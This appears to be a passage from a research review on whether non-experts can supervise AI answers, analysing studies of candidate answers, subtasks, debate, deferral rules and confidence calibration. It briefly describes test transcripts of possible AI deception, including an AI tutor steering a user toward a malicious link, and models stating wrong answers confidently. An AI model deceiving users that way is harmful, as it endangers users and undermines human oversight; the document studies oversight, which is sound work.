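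A language model marked whether each behaviour appeared in participants' written notes, so the figures don't show how often participants did each thing. A participant counted as a verifier if she mentioned cross-checking even once. The 83% could therefore include people who checked one claim in two months. The figure also doesn't show whether checking exposed any errors.

Deference was correlated with higher scores. Nobody assigned participants to defer more or less, so the correlation could reflect easier questions, on which the models agreed and there was less to argue about. Schoeffer and colleagues' arithmetic also predicts this correlation for people who can't tell good advice from bad. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that participants were good at judging when to defer.

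Participants most often named explaining concepts (35%) or finding information (25%) as the AI's most useful contribution, and only 12% named detecting errors. But the researchers estimated that access to AI raised the share of responses in which people corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, while the amount of independent explanation and research did not clearly change. The confidence interval for that estimate is wide, from 6 to 67 points, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with the raw counts, in which only 16.9% of participants with AI mentioned correcting a major error at least once, compared with 10.3% of those without it.

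One of the other cohort's long tasks gives a better hint about where the help came from. The researchers gave all the participants a key scientific paper. Those without AI scored 58.2% and those with AI scored 53.4%, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues think AI would otherwise have helped participants find the right literature, but handing out the paper made that search unnecessary. The result is not a clean test of that idea, because the instructions accidentally left out part of the task.

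Participants gave answers every half hour. With AI, their scores rose during the session on most question sets, while web-only scores stayed largely flat. Scale AI's own summary of the study also reports that the AI group's advantage generally lasted and often grew. Following the same person on the same question avoids a problem with Bowman and colleagues' data, where hard questions could have made conversations both longer and less successful. But it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the person's judgement or from the models' additional attempts. Participants with AI were more confident at every checkpoint, but participants in both conditions were overconfident.

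### From answering questions to practical work

Better written answers need not mean better practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models of the same generation. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. With so few successes, different results for one or two people could have reversed the order, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, estimates that an average novice's success rate with AI is plausibly between 0.69 and 2.4 times the rate without it. That range allows for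 a modest benefit but not for a gain like the one on the short-answer questions. People with AI showed some signs of a modest benefit, with higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and more progress through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can demonstrate manual skills. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices didn't know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete reply or to decide what to ask next. Heavier use of the AI did not predict success on the one task with enough successes to test this.

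## Candidate answers, subtasks and debate

A non-expert given one AI answer can accept it or look for errors. Researchers have tried to give people more to judge by having the AI show several possible answers, hand over only the steps it is unsure about, or argue both sides. Xu and colleagues tested candidate answers and subtasks on the question sets compared earlier. They also tried choosing between the person's answer and the AI's for each question.

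GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer was compared with the majority answer of three laypeople. The main comparison covers 952 questions from eight of the nine sources, leaving out the ninth because the AI got 98% of it right. The laypeople scored 49.9% and the AI 68.9%. On GPQA Diamond the scores were 44.3% and 68.2%, and on Humanity's Last Exam 12.5% and 19.3%. The laypeople's scores may overstate their ability, since they could consult other AI tools and the right answer to every GPQA question was listed first.

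The researchers offered help only on the questions where the AI was least confident, because a person's judgement should help most there. The test portion had 122 such questions. The table shows how many each method got right, counting the majority answer where people took part.

| Questions (number) | People without this help | People with two candidate answers | People with subtasks | AI alone |
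|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (12) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (11) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| FACTS Search, facts to look up (20) | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY, long stories (16) | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench, mostly reasoning puzzles (46) | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Transcripts of possible AI deception (17) | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All (122) | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Only the top two rows contain expert-written, search-resistant questions, with 23 in total. One more or one fewer correct answer changes the GPQA score by eight percentage points.

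### Two candidate answers

GPT-5-mini, which could search the web and run code, wrote its two most likely answers and briefly explained each. Forty-six participants read both candidates, then gave their own answers. Counting each person's answer separately, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so people with help did better by about two answers in 366.

The gain nearly disappears when three people vote. The majority answer was right on 35.2% of questions without the candidate answers and 38.5% with them, a difference of four questions. All four came from the deception transcripts, where participants judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. On the other 105 questions, the majority was right on 34 both with and without them.

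Voting corrected fewer mistakes when everyone had help from the same AI, as it did on Bowman and colleagues' exam questions. It added almost seven points to the scores of people without the candidate answers, but almost nothing to the scores of people who had them.

Splitting the individual answers by whether the AI was right shows where the help came from.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
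|---|---|---|
| Without the candidates | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With the candidates | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain | 17.4 points | 5.3 points |

Weighted by the number of questions, about two thirds of the overall gain came from questions the AI got right. Only that part was statistically significant, and Xu and colleagues conclude that people mainly adopted correct suggestions and did not get better at overriding wrong ones. They are probably right, but the experiment was too small to confirm it, because the difference between the gains on questions the AI got right and those it got wrong could be due to chance.

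When the AI's usual answer was wrong, participants adopted one of its two candidates 61% of the time. Some of those choices were sensible because the other candidate was sometimes correct. Of the answers taken from the candidates, 22% were right, compared with 29% of answers from people who rejected both. So nearly half of all answers to these questions were wrong answers taken from the AI.

Xu and colleagues also read the questions on which the help had made a difference, or should have. In 24 cases, a correct candidate changed the majority answer from wrong to right. In 20 cases, the majority missed the correct answer although it was one of the two candidates shown. In another 15, neither candidate was correct, and the majority answer, which had been right without help, became wrong.

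Candidate answers worked best when they made checking easier. Someone who missed a detail in a long story can go back and look for it once she has a specific answer to test. Candidates did harm on tedious questions, such as working through a deeply nested logical expression, where a careful person could find the answer but an AI's suggestion let people skip the work. Specialists' questions pose a more basic problem, because a layperson with two plausible answers about organic chemistry has no passage to go back to.

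Participants also seemed to settle on the first candidate and discount the second. A larger follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), tried to prevent this by showing people three candidates in random order and hiding the AI's ranking. Its 3,957 questions concerned AI safety, culture and everyday facts, and were not chosen to resist search. When the AI's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people still rarely found the right one. On two of the question sets, they picked it in only 11% and 16% of the cases where they chose a listed candidate. The order on the screen therefore can't be the whole problem, and the wrong candidate may have looked better.

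In that study the candidates made people worse at correcting the AI. On questions the AI got wrong, the majority of three people was right 36.7% of the time without the candidates and 20.6% with them. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions the AI got right, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. Xu and colleagues saw no such fall, perhaps because their participants' accuracy was already low. On the questions Xu and colleagues chose, people without the candidates were right only 19% of the time when the AI was wrong. Shi and colleagues have no record of assigning people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups could account for some of the drop.

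### Splitting a question into subtasks

Another approach is to let the AI do the parts it can do and ask a person about the rest. GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. A participant had to answer any subtask rated below 0.8 and could also correct the answers to the others. GPT-5-mini then combined the results into a final answer. On average, it produced about nine subtasks per question and passed fewer than two to the participant.

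Dividing questions into subtasks produced one right answer out of 12 on GPQA Diamond, compared with six when people answered the whole question and four for the AI. With only 12 questions, the drop could be due to chance, but Xu and colleagues' reading of the individual cases suggests why the method would fail there. The one success was a chemical synthesis in which each reagent acts on the product of the previous step, so the subtasks followed the order of the reactions. Most of the other questions required several kinds of expert evidence at once, for example to work out a molecule's structure from its spectrum while also identifying its symmetry. Dividing such a problem gives a layperson parts as specialised as the original question.

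On some GPQA questions, she had no required part because the AI rated its confidence in every subtask at 0.90 or higher and passed none of them to her. It still reached a wrong final answer. The method relies on the AI's confidence ratings to identify weak steps, so if the AI is confidently wrong about a step, the person who might have questioned that step is not asked to review it.

With subtasks, people answered two of the 11 Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly, up from none. One was about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about the angles at which a textile is permeable. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks gave people something specific to look up on questions they would not otherwise have known how to start. They write that no other condition scored above zero on these questions, but in their results, people given two candidate answers also got two right. The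 subtasks may have helped, but two correct answers are weak evidence of that.

FACTS Search questions divide more naturally into subtasks, since many chain several facts together and a person can look up each one. The AI passed almost half of its subtasks to people, and the score rose from nine to eleven out of 20. The improvement on long stories, from six to ten out of 16, is less informative about people because the AI passed them only 0.5% of those subtasks. The final answers were therefore nearly all the AI's own work, and the score equalled what the AI scored alone.

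The method did worst on the deception transcripts, getting all 17 yes-or-no questions wrong, when random guessing would get about half right. In one transcript, an AI tutor talks about gardening while trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, on some logic puzzles, the AI translated each statement into formal logic with full confidence but left out the step of solving the puzzle. Xu and colleagues propose requiring the AI to include the step that decides the answer.

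Subtasks did not raise accuracy more where the AI was right than where it was wrong, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that people relied on the AI less. The deception questions complicate this finding, because they made up 14 of the 46 questions that the AI got right, and the subtask method always failed on them. Without the deception questions, people with subtasks were right about 52% of the time when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants saw the AI's answers to the subtasks, so it is hard to say how much they could have relied on those answers.

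In Shi and colleagues' follow-up, the AI had to explain how each subtask related to the original question. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the largest question set, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

### Choosing between the person and the AI

If people and AI make different mistakes, a team could do better than either by using the AI's answer on some questions and the person's on others, without anyone changing their mind. Xu and colleagues tried several rules for choosing between the answers. The simplest used the AI's answer unless its confidence fell below a threshold, which they set on a separate part of the data. Other rules also used the person's confidence.

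The best rules scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. The difference is four questions out of 952, and the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. A breakdown of the questions shows that the rules had little room to improve on the AI's answers.

| Who was right | Questions | Share | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% | 0.77 |
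| Only the people | 85 | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 0.52 |

A rule that always picked the right answer when either the people or the AI had it would score 77.8%. It would beat the AI alone only on the 8.9% of questions that only the people got right. That share would have been nearly twice as large if people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's. But the same questions tend to be hard for both, so people were right on only 29% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with about half of all questions.

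The AI's confidence did little to identify those 85 questions. It was lowest on questions that neither side could answer, so low confidence mostly indicated that a question was hard, rather than that a layperson could correct the AI. One of the best rules sent only nine of the 85 to people. Since the net gain was four, it must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong human ones. Even the best threshold chosen in hindsight would have scored only 69.5%.

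Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, because people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of their questions. They tried many combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best-scoring rule for each combination after seeing the results, the score averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

### Why it worked for fact-checking

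Jain and colleagues did achieve complementarity with a similar rule. Their participants judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate, and high-quality raters had supplied the answer key. The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

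The AI scored 87.7% and the participants' majority vote scored 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the participants were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the participants' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3%, a significant improvement on the AI alone.

The gain from any such rule is

share of questions sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those questions)

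For the fact-checkers this is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues' low-confidence questions made up a similar share of their test set, 12.8%, but people scored 35.2% on them and the AI scored 37.7%, so sending them all to people would have lowered the overall score by 0.3 points. The rules did slightly better only because they were more selective.

The main difference is probably that a layperson can often check a factual sentence by searching. Xu and colleagues' results support this. Three of the four questions they gained came from FACTS Search, where people beat the AI on its low-confidence questions by nine to six. That raised the FACTS Search score by 1.7 points, almost the same gain as in Jain and colleagues' study. The fourth came from GPQA Diamond, where the people's lead of six to four is too small to mean much and may be partly due to the flaws in that data. The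 rule gained nothing on Humanity's Last Exam. If questions resist search, laypeople will correctly answer few of those the AI gets wrong.

Jain and colleagues then gave people help on the low-confidence sentences, comparing nine displays with no help. The only display that clearly raised overall accuracy showed the AI's search results and selected quotations but left out its reasoning, verdict and confidence. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help.

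The combined score reached 91.3% when participants saw quotations for the low-confidence sentences and the AI's verdicts were used for the rest. Practice may explain part of that score, because the researchers let people from earlier rounds take part. In a later round, more practised participants brought the combined score to 90.3% without help. By then, the quotations gave no clear benefit, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they scored, which tends to overstate how well a rule would work on new ones.

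Jain and colleagues did not test the evidence-only display on search-resistant questions, where a layperson may be unable to tell what a quotation proves.

### Reading a debate

One of the nine displays showed the AI's full arguments both for and against the sentence being accurate. People who saw both did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than people without help, even when the AI was right. The display had twice as much text as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some participants ignored it. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants read short arguments for both answers before talking to a chatbot, and they seemed to benefit only on questions the AI got wrong.

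In a debate, each side can also answer the other, so a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument may recognise it once an opponent points it out. Many debate experiments have used stories that the debaters can read and the judge can't, so that a quotation can expose a false claim. A specialist's question usually comes with no such text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates without one.

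The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In one pair, the true claim is that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false claim is that it supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false claim. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each development.

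Each participant chose between two claims, read a debate about them, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for the two claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92).

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is partly due to an unlucky start. With two options, 41.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who forgot their first answer and guessed would have improved by almost nine points. The final 57.6% is not clearly above 50% with so few people. Two other groups read debates before a discussion. One improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither change was significant alone. Together, the three groups improved from about 48% to 59%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. About ten points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than sixteen.

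Other participants talked to a single AI adviser and could ask it questions. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers assigned the adviser each claim in turn, so it argued for the false one half the time, and someone who always believed it would have scored 50%. The result suggests that people couldn't tell an honest adviser from a misleading one. It does not show that debate is better than an AI giving its own best answer, because the adviser did not choose its side, as it would in open consultancy.

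The AI's own answer would probably have been far more accurate. Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges and recorded their answers before they read any debate. Five models that the researchers considered weaker than the debaters, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, got between 85% and 93% right. A participant who copied any of them would have beaten the people who read debates by more than 25 percentage points. On these claims, debate recovered only a small part of the models' knowledge, although it is meant for cases where nobody can trust the AI's own answer.

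Those high scores also suggest that the facts are well documented. The researchers chose developments that most people would not know about, but did not test whether people could find the answers with a web browser. A gain here may therefore not carry over to questions like those in GPQA.

Combining several people's judgements after the debate gave the highest scores. When groups voted, with confident members' votes counting more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the participants did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

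AI judges responded to the debates differently from people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is below chance. A researcher who tested debate only on Gemma would have concluded that it does harm.

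## Whether people's confidence follows the AI's correctness

A non-expert who can't correct an AI's mistakes could still be useful if she knew which of its answers to doubt. She could act on the answers she was sure of and pass the rest to a specialist. This works only if she is more confident when the AI is right than when it is wrong. In the experiments that recorded confidence, people were usually only somewhat more confident when the AI was right, and AI help tended to raise their confidence in wrong answers as well.

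### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Discrimination is how much more confidence people place in the AI's right answers than in its wrong ones. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 75 right, and three people estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

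| Person | What she says | Average confidence in right and wrong answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 75% for every answer | 75% and 75% | 0 | 0.19 |
| Beth | 90% for each right answer, 80% for each wrong one | 90% and 80% | 45 | 0.17 |
| Clare | 90% for 80 answers (72 of them right), 15% for the other 20 (3 of them right) | 87% and 39% | 0 | 0.10 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but she gives every answer the same rating, so she can't tell the AI's errors from its successes. Beth is badly calibrated, because every answer she rates at 80% is wrong. But she always rates right answers above wrong ones, so anyone who knew this could use her ratings to find all 25 errors. Researchers can often repair poor calibration by rescaling people's ratings, if they have enough questions with known answers to work out the scale. Rescaling can't help Anna, because her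 ratings would still all be the same.

To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort the answers into *B* groups by stated confidence. If *c* is the confidence in a group and *a* is the share of its answers that are correct, then

calibration error = (1/*B*) × sum over groups of |*a* − *c*|

Bowman and colleagues used a plain average over five groups, so a group of five answers counts as much as a group of fifty. If 39% of the answers in the 42% group are correct, for example, that group contributes an error of 3 points. Other researchers give more weight to groups with more answers, which would reduce Beth's error from 45 to 27.5 points.

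The Brier score is the average squared distance between what people say and what turns out to be true. Let *f* be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let *o* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over *N* answers,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × sum over answers of (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. The score combines calibration and discrimination, which is why Beth does slightly better than Anna. Some researchers add up the squared distances for all the options. With two options this doubles the score, so a person who always says 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25.

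AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) applies the measure to AI models' confidence in their own answers and describes 0.5 as chance and 1.0 as perfect. Anna would get 0.5, Beth 1.0 and Clare 0.82. One method of reading a model's uncertainty averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In the paper's example of weak discrimination, a model with well-calibrated confidence gives wrong answers 25% of the time, and reducing that to 5% means discarding more than half of its correct answers.

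### Confidence with and without the AI

In Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment, participants' average confidence on exam questions was 54% without the assistant and 80% with it. Their accuracy rose less, from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Their calibration error rose from 6 to 12, even though they saw the correct answer after each question.

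The result was the opposite for questions about long stories. With the assistant, confidence rose from 38% to 75%, accuracy rose from 49% to 77%, and calibration error fell from 17 to 7. People who had no time to read the story underestimated their accuracy when they worked without the assistant, but they could check the assistant's claims against the text.

Combining several people's answers produced overconfidence. On the exam questions, the four participants' joint answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. The joint answer was wrong on 22 questions in total, and about 16 of those errors had maximum confidence. A supervisor who rechecked only the less confident answers would have missed those 16 or so errors.

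The voting rule explains much of this. Bowman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the four people gave each option. If the products are rescaled to add up to 1, two people who are each 80% sure of the same answer produce a joint confidence of about 98%, even if the other two have no opinion. Multiplying is reasonable when people reach their answers independently, but these people had all consulted the same assistant.

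Recchia and colleagues measured discrimination more directly in their chatbot experiment. Before the conversation, people gave the AI's answer an average probability of about 53%, without knowing that it was the AI's. The conversation raised their log odds on that answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Log odds are the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), so starting from 53%,

- when the AI was right, ln(0.53 / 0.47) + 1.51 = 1.63, which is a probability of about 84%
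- when the AI was wrong, ln(0.53 / 0.47) + 0.80 = 0.92, which is a probability of about 72%

(The conversion assumes the same starting point for both. In fact people probably began slightly closer to the right answers, since they scored a little above chance unaided.)

A person who knew only that the AI was right three times out of four should have multiplied her odds by three, a rise of 1.10 in log odds, and ended at about 77% confidence. Participants ended above 77% when the AI was right and below it when the AI was wrong, so they did detect something about the quality of its answers. But their confidence in wrong answers was still fairly high at 72%, only about 12 points lower than their confidence in right ones.

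### Why the more trusting group had the better Brier score

In that experiment, participants who read arguments for both answers before talking to the chatbot did better on the questions the AI got wrong. But their Brier score was 0.376, significantly worse than the 0.329 of participants who only talked to the chatbot.

Recchia and colleagues do not give their scoring formula, but the figures make sense only if they added the squared distances for both options. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would then score 0.5, and both groups did better than that. If the formula counted only one option, that person would score 0.25, and both groups would have done worse despite answering about 70% of the questions correctly.

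Their explanation for the difference is that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but one put more confidence in the AI, which was usually right. A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose that a person can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and gives every answer the same probability *q*. If the AI is right 75% of the time, her expected score is

0.375 + 2 × (*q* − 0.75)²

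If she raises *q* from 60% to 75%, her score improves from 0.42 to 0.375. This improvement almost exactly matches the difference between the two groups, even though she has not detected any errors. With an AI that was right only half the time, the same increase in trust would worsen her score from 0.52 to 0.625. Recchia and colleagues caution that their result may not hold in such conditions.

But greater trust can't be the whole explanation. Starting from 53%, the average changes in log odds imply that belief in the AI's answer ended at about 85% in the more trusting group and 77% in the other. Under the formula, giving every AI answer a 77% chance of being correct scores slightly better than giving every one 85%. These averages hide differences between individual answers, though, and the formula heavily penalises very low probabilities. Giving an AI answer a 20% chance leads to an expected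 score of 0.98.

The more trusting group's score of 0.329 is also better than 0.375, the best anyone can get by giving every answer the same probability, so their confidence must have carried some information about which answers were right. The other group scored 0.376, which is what they would have got by copying every AI answer and giving each one 75% confidence. They caught more of the AI's errors, but their poor calibration cancelled out the benefit.

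### Certainty on hard biology questions

Zhang and colleagues found much greater overconfidence among the novices who worked on biology tasks for long periods. When people said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average with AI and about 35% without it. From about 40% stated confidence upwards, people with AI scored higher than equally confident people without it, and the researchers conclude that AI help improved calibration.

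AI help probably narrowed the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy, but mainly by making their answers better. If accuracy rises while people feel just as sure, the gap narrows whether or not they have become better at spotting mistakes. Certainty may even have become a weaker sign that an answer was right. People who were certain were right about seven times as often as the overall rate of 5% without AI, but less than three times as often as the overall rate of 17% with it. This comparison is rough because the figures combine tasks of very different difficulty.

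The all-or-nothing scoring on some question sets also makes people look more overconfident. A participant who judges each of five statements correctly 85% of the time will get all five right on only 44% of questions. Someone who feels sure of each statement may not notice how much less likely they are to get all five right.

People also overestimate themselves on questions that need no specialist knowledge. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (2024), Fernandes and colleagues had people answer 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI's help. On average, participants thought they had got about 17 right, but they had got about 13. Unlike a question about virology, a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, so lack of expertise can't fully explain the error. A single estimate of a total score measures overconfidence but not discrimination,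 because a person could overestimate her total and still know which answers were most likely to be wrong.

### Length and confident wording

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by something else, such as how well the AI explains it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations convey how likely an answer is to be right. They showed 301 people questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Some were short trivia questions. Others came from the exam collection that Bowman and colleagues used, and most participants didn't know enough to answer those.

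People who saw ordinary explanations overestimated the AI's accuracy. Their judgements also separated its right answers from its wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did, a measure calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the model's reliability that its explanations didn't convey.

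Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers selected them so that the model's confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would expect better. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, though. In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

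When the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. The improvement depends on how well that confidence predicts correctness, because an explanation worded to match high confidence in a wrong answer would also sound confident.

Models that choose their own wording often use confident phrases for wrong answers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked three models to answer exam questions and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt with each answer. When the models used a confident phrase in English, GPT-4o was wrong 11% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, 38%. Neither Llama model was significantly more accurate when it used a confident phrase than when it used a doubtful one.

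To test how an AI's wording affects whether people rely on it, the researchers asked bilingual participants very hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. Participants saw only the opening words of the AI's reply, for example "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. On average, they relied on confidently worded replies about 65% of the time, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

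Rathi and colleagues calculate that if people rely on two thirds of the strongly worded English replies and 38% of those replies are wrong, they will accept a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. But the calculation combines accuracy on exam questions with people's behaviour on geography questions. The geography questions also differ from specialists' questions because anyone can look up a capital city. People in the experiment could always choose to look up the answer instead of trusting the AI, so they might rely on confident wording even more when they can't look it up.

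Models rarely express certainty or doubt in this way unless asked to. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, so an AI can inspire confidence just by answering without expressing doubt.

### Agreement with a first guess

People also trust an AI more when it agrees with them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team first gave its own answer to a question, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems before settling on a joint answer. The question writers aimed for questions that neither people nor AI could easily answer alone, so that each could fill the other's gaps.

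The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and a randomly chosen AI was right 59% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 81% of the time. Teams rarely rejected a correct AI answer when their own was wrong. But when one of the two AI systems gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt the other's correct answer in about 60% of cases. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias.

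That figure counts only cases in which the shared answer was wrong, and siding with the majority is often sensible. Suppose the team and both AI systems make mistakes independently, with the accuracies above, and two wrong answers match one time in ten. If the team and one AI agree while the other AI differs, the shared answer is more than seven times as likely to be right as the other one. Some questions mislead everyone, so real mistakes are not independent and the true advantage is smaller. But a team that always abandoned its answer in this situation would probably lose points.

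For a non-expert with a specialist's question, agreement means much less. Recchia and colleagues' participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI, and the AI was right 75% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, an AI answer that matched a participant's first guess was right with probability

(0.75 × 0.55) / (0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45) = 0.79

When the AI contradicted a non-expert's guess, it was right with probability 0.71. Agreement should therefore make her only slightly more confident. If she feels much surer because the AI agreed, she is giving her guess far more weight than it deserves.

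The AI systems' stated confidence was of little use when the players and the AI disagreed. Teams that changed their answer because of a confidence score were right only 52% of the time. In one game, an AI interrupted a question about a man with a large head and a colourful top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ.

Explanations helped more, but players often chose them for the wrong reasons, favouring those that quoted the question or used similar words. Another language model's judgement of whether the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently was a better guide to whether the AI was right. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question were more popular and more often correct.

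Teams also improved at choosing between AI systems that disagreed. The share of correct choices rose from 27% to 88% over the tournament, though the rounds had different themes and may not have been equally hard. Players kept seeing which systems had been right, so they could learn which to trust, but real supervisors don't get this feedback.

AI advice can also raise people's confidence in themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In an experiment with 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive AI advice ended up more confident in both the AI and their own planning. The researchers had removed an important step from each piece of advice. People who chose to get the advice, or relied on it, wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss important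 information. Planning an event has no single correct answer, so the study can't measure calibration, but it suggests that a fuller answer can make people feel more capable without helping them notice what is missing.

### An AI that is almost always wrong

When an AI is usually right, growing confidence in its answers is partly justified. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, removed that justification by choosing questions that their AI almost always got wrong. The questions were about visual details that online text seldom mentions, such as the colour of the team's uniform in the film *Bend It Like Beckham*. Each participant saw six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

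The experiment that measured confidence had 812 participants. Those without AI and with no money at stake had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and were right 28% of the time. Those who could ask the AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and were right 10% of the time. Read as percentages, the first group's average confidence was within 2 points of its accuracy, while the second group's was about 66 points too high.

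The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported similar figures, with accuracy falling from 27% to 9% and confidence rising from 30% to 76%. It also reported that the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 44% to 3%, but that result comes from an earlier experiment that did not ask about confidence. In the experiment that produced the confidence figures, the share fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that asking people how confident they were may have encouraged them to guess.

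Unlike specialists' questions, these call for no training, and anyone who has recently watched the film may know the answer or can watch it again to check. The AI was also worse than the people using it, whereas in sandwiching it is better. Three leading models the researchers tested were often right on all but the hardest question, so participants familiar with such models had some reason to trust what they were told. Someone who gives every AI answer a 76% chance of being right would be well calibrated with an AI that is right 76% of the time, even without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment shows how little warning people got from the wrong answers, but it can't measure this ability, called discrimination, because there were hardly any right answers to compare them with.

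Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely right than wrong. People with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, which made answering look worthwhile. They declined 2% of the questions, got 17% right and lost more than six cents per question on average. People without AI had an average confidence of 37.7 but declined only 21%, which suggests that they too answered more often than they should have. They lost between one and three cents per question.

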